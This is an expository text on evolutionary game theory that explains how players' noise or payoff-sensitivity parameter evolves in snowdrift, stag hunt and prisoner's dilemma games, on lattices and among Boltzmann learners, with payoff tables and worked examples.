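Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2026), in *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, combine a fast process with a slow one. In the fast process, two players take turns revising by the logit rule, as in the earlier two-player stag hunt, but each has their own fixed β. Their long-run average payoffs depend on both βs. In the slow process, players from a large population meet in such pairs, and those with higher average payoffs have more offspring, who inherit their β, occasionally with a small change. A mutant β can spread if a player with it earns more against a player with the common β than two players with the common β earn against each other.

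Couto and colleagues prove that when a population starts at β = 0, β rises at first in practically every game with two players and two strategies. How β changes after that depends on the payoffs.

In most prisoner's dilemmas, β keeps rising. Suppose cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 0.5 and raises the partner's by 1.5. Whatever the partner does, a player then cooperates 27% of the time at β = 2 and 8% of the time at β = 5. Two players with β = 2 get 0.27 each. If one of them has β = 5, that player gets 0.37 and the partner gets −0.02. Two players with β = 5 get 0.08 each. A higher β therefore raises a player's own payoff, but the average payoff falls as β rises across the population.

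As an exception, β stops at a finite value when defecting gains very little against a cooperator and much more against a defector. A partner is then noticeably more likely to cooperate with someone who cooperates, so a player who occasionally cooperates can do better.

### How the less precise player gains

The snowdrift game in their main example has these payoffs:

| | Other shovels | Other waits |
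|---|---|---|
| Shovel | 1 | 0.1 |
| Wait | 1.5 | 0 |

In both pure equilibria, one player shovels and the other waits, and each player would rather be the one who waits. In their 2025 preprint, Couto and colleagues matched a player with β = 5 against one with β = 15. The less precise player averaged 0.86 and the more precise one 0.52. Solving their model gives these shares of time:

| Outcome | Share of time | Payoff at β = 5 | Payoff at β = 15 |
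|---|---|---|---|
| Only the β = 15 player shovels | 53.7% | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Only the β = 5 player shovels | 29.6% | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Both wait | 14.6% | 0 | 0 |
| Both shovel | 2.1% | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the β = 5 player is shovelling alone. Stopping would lower this player's payoff by only 0.1, so on revising, the player switches to waiting with probability 0.38. If that happens, both players wait and earn nothing. When the β = 15 player next revises, shovelling would raise that player's payoff from 0 to 0.1, so the player starts shovelling with probability 0.82, which swaps the roles.

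The β = 15 player could swap the roles back in the same way, but stops shovelling with probability only 0.18 at each revision. The β = 5 player would now lose 0.5 by shovelling too, and starts to with probability 0.08. So the less responsive player gets the other to shovel, without planning to and without the other knowing either player's β.

A player with too much noise wastes the advantage, because it also leaves the better equilibrium by mistake. Against a partner with β = 16, a player earns 0.88 with β = 5 but only 0.74 with β = 2.

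Couto and colleagues compare this with the "red king" effect in biology. When two species benefit each other, the one that evolves more slowly can get the larger share of the benefit, because the faster one adapts to the slower one.

### Where β stops rising

The same model gives the average payoff for every pairing of β = 5 and β = 15:

| Own β | Partner has β = 5 | Partner has β = 15 |
|---|---|---|
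| 5 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| 15 | 0.52 | 0.72 |

A player earns more with β = 5 than with β = 15, whichever of the two values the partner has, yet two players with β = 15 do better than two with β = 5. The choice between these values is therefore a prisoner's dilemma. Other values can produce a different game. In the published version of the paper, which compares β = 2 with β = 16, each player does best with the value the partner doesn't have, although the differences are small.

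Starting from zero, β rises because more precise players spend less time in outcomes where both shovel or both wait. As everyone becomes more precise, the disadvantage of yielding grows, until the two effects cancel at β = 5.58. At that point, no mutant with a slightly higher or lower β can spread, and everyone earns 0.63 on average. They would earn 0.65 if they all chose at random and close to 0.8 if all had a very high β.

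β stops at a finite value only in some snowdrift games. The conditions that Couto and colleagues derive amount to this: a player must lose more by leaving the equilibrium they prefer than by leaving the other one. In the game above, the losses are 0.5 and 0.1. In the earlier snowdrift game, with payoffs of 0.75, 0.5, 1 and 0, they are 0.25 and 0.5. Noise there mostly makes players give up the better role, so β should rise without limit.

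### Populations that split

A third outcome occurs in the stag hunt with payoffs 1, −0.8, 0.9 and 0, where β rises to 3.01 and both higher and lower values can then invade. In the simulations, the population split into one group that chose almost at random and another that nearly always played a best response.

Two extreme values show why such groups can live together. These are the average payoffs for β = 0 and β = 20:

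| Own β | Partner has β = 0 | Partner has β = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.275 | 0.294 |
| 20 | 0.395 | 0.000 |

Two precise players get stuck hunting hare and earn nothing. A player who chooses at random hunts stag half the time, and a precise partner soon follows. This pair hunts stag together 33% of the time and is mismatched 28% of the time, compared with 25% and 50% for two random players. Each type does best against the other, so neither can drive the other out. If only these two types existed, the population would settle at about 71% random players, and everyone would earn 0.28 on average, compared with 0.10 before the split, at β = 3.01.

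The split needs a large population. In a population at β = 3.01, a mutant with β = 2 earns only about 0.0001 more than the others, and one with β = 5 about 0.0009 more. In a small population, drift would outweigh such advantages. Couto and colleagues simulated 20,000 players. When two of them competed to reproduce, the higher earner won with a probability given by the Fermi function, using a selection intensity that was fixed at 30 and, unlike β, did not evolve.

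β splits the population only when hare is risk-dominant. If stag is risk-dominant, precision leads both players to the outcome they prefer, and β rises without limit. Bairagya and Chakraborty (2025), in *Coordinating cooperation in stag-hunt game*, also find an advantage for less rational players. In a coordination game that they derive from the stag hunt, a population of players with a form of bounded rationality resists invasion by more rational ones.

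Couto and colleagues also found all three patterns in public goods games with three players, even though one player's noise should have less influence on each of the others in a larger group. They also tried four other learning rules, including two kinds of reinforcement learning. The results for a given game often changed with the rule, but under every rule the equivalent of β settled at a finite value in some games.

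### Copying the noise level on a lattice

Physicists had earlier let noise levels evolve in models where players imitate one another. *Evolving learning rules and emergence of cooperation in spatial Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008) describes players on a lattice who adopt a neighbour's update rule whenever they copy its strategy. In *Selection of dynamical rules in spatial Prisoner's Dilemma games*, Szabó, Szolnoki and Vukov (2009) applied the idea to the noise level K. In *Selection of noise level in strategy adoption for spatial social dilemmas*, Szolnoki, Vukov and Szabó (2009) extended it to a wider range of payoffs.

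The players follow the earlier lattice model, except that each uses their own K when deciding whether to copy a neighbour's strategy. A separate draw with the same probability determines whether the player copies the neighbour's K.

In one run on a square grid with b = 1.05, each player started with one of five values of K, and only one value was left after each player had about 1,000 chances to copy. The highest K disappeared first. Wherever cooperators and defectors can coexist in the prisoner's dilemma, the surviving K is slightly below the value that would make cooperation most common if every player had it. This is probably because players with the same K end up next to each other. If that K helps cooperators survive, the whole neighbourhood earns more, and players at its edge copy that K from their more successful neighbours.

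On the kagome lattice, where cooperators do well without noise, K falls towards zero if b is above about 1.18. Below that value, K can have two end points. At b = 1.1, K goes to zero if all the starting values are below 0.038, and to 0.212 if they are all above it. It also goes to 0.212 if the starting values cover the whole range.

This selection stops once everyone uses the same strategy, because all players then earn the same and K drifts. On a two-dimensional lattice, one value can take a very long time to take over, and which one does is a matter of chance. Szolnoki and colleagues restarted the selection with rare strategy mutations. At b = 1.1, just above the range where cooperators survive by imitation alone, these mutations led to a K of about 0.25.

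### Temperatures among many learners

Lesmana and colleagues let K evolve among their 256 Boltzmann learners with random interactions. Every learner starts with a K drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. At each step, the learner whose current action has the lowest estimated value drops out. A newcomer with no experience replaces it, with a new K drawn from the same range.

In the long run, learners at each K drop out at the same rate as they arrive. Newcomers arrive evenly across the range, so the number of learners at a given K is proportional to how long they last. When each new reward has a weight of 0.75 in the estimates, learners with K above about 0.8 last seven steps on average. Those with K near zero last about 3,200 steps and are about 12 times as common in the population as among newcomers. The average K settles between 0.12 and 0.14, which corresponds to a β of 7 or 8.

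Learners with K below a boundary of roughly 0.33 to 0.38 are more common in the population than among newcomers, and learners with K above it are rarer. The boundary depends on how quickly learners forget old rewards, and it lies in the range where a population with one shared K stops freezing. Above that range, every run has the same long-run pattern of rewards.

Lesmana and colleagues explain the position of the boundary by following what happens after a replacement. The newcomer's action makes some learners change theirs, which can set off a cascade of further changes. A learner with a very low K has usually found an action that suits its partners, and it loses its place only if a large cascade turns most of them against it. If each change causes fewer than one further change on average, large cascades almost never happen. If each causes more than one, the many learners with a high K fluctuate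 so much that one of them is nearly always the worst off, and the population's average K falls as they drop out. The two effects balance when each change causes about one more.

Populations that started with high, mixed or slightly low noise levels (K) all reached this state. A population that started with every K below 0.06 instead stayed at an average K of about 0.05.

The evolving population earned more than learners with any single fixed K. But when Lesmana and colleagues kept the evolved values of K and stopped replacing learners, rewards fell below those at the best fixed K. So the gain came from continually replacing learners, which keeps improving the worst-placed part of the system, and not from the evolved values of K.

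### Precision and rationality

None of the three models makes precision costly, but they differ in almost everything else:

| | Two-player games | Lattice | Random interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision | Logit rule | Fermi imitation | Boltzmann choice from learned estimates |
| Partners | One at a time, for many rounds | Four fixed neighbours | Everyone |
| How β or K changes | Higher earners have more offspring | Players copy a neighbour's K | The worst-off learner gives way to one with a random K |
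| Result | β rises, stops or splits | One K is left | Many values of K, mostly low |

Whether partners respond to each other probably matters more than the speed of change, which Couto and colleagues consider the most important difference between their work and the lattice studies. Strategies and K evolve at the same rate in the lattice studies, but Szolnoki and colleagues also slowed down one of the two processes and found that the same K survived. In the two-player games, β determines which of two partners gives way, and a player can gain at the other's expense. Imitators on the lattice don't work out a reply to anyone, so they can't be pushed into yielding.

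The preprint treated β as a measure of rationality. The published version calls it payoff sensitivity, and its title replaces "boundedly rational" with "noisy". The new name fits better because a player with β = 15 in the snowdrift game responds accurately to what the partner is doing now but doesn't look ahead. A player who looked ahead might keep waiting when both wait, since giving in earns 0.1 and holding out may soon earn 1.5. Some people in Lim and Neary's experiment described holding out in a similar way, and a fitted logit rule would count their choices as noise.

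A finite β in people need not come from a strategic advantage either. In the prisoner's dilemma with a cost of 0.5, a player with β = 5 loses only 0.04 per round through mistaken cooperation, and at β = 15 the loss is 0.0003. If careful thought takes even a little effort, that would be enough to stop β from rising. Comparing the two snowdrift games could distinguish these explanations, provided people's β has had time to adapt to each game. If noise is a strategic advantage, β should stay low only in the game where the preferred role is harder to leave. If the effort of thinking limits β, it should stay finite in both.
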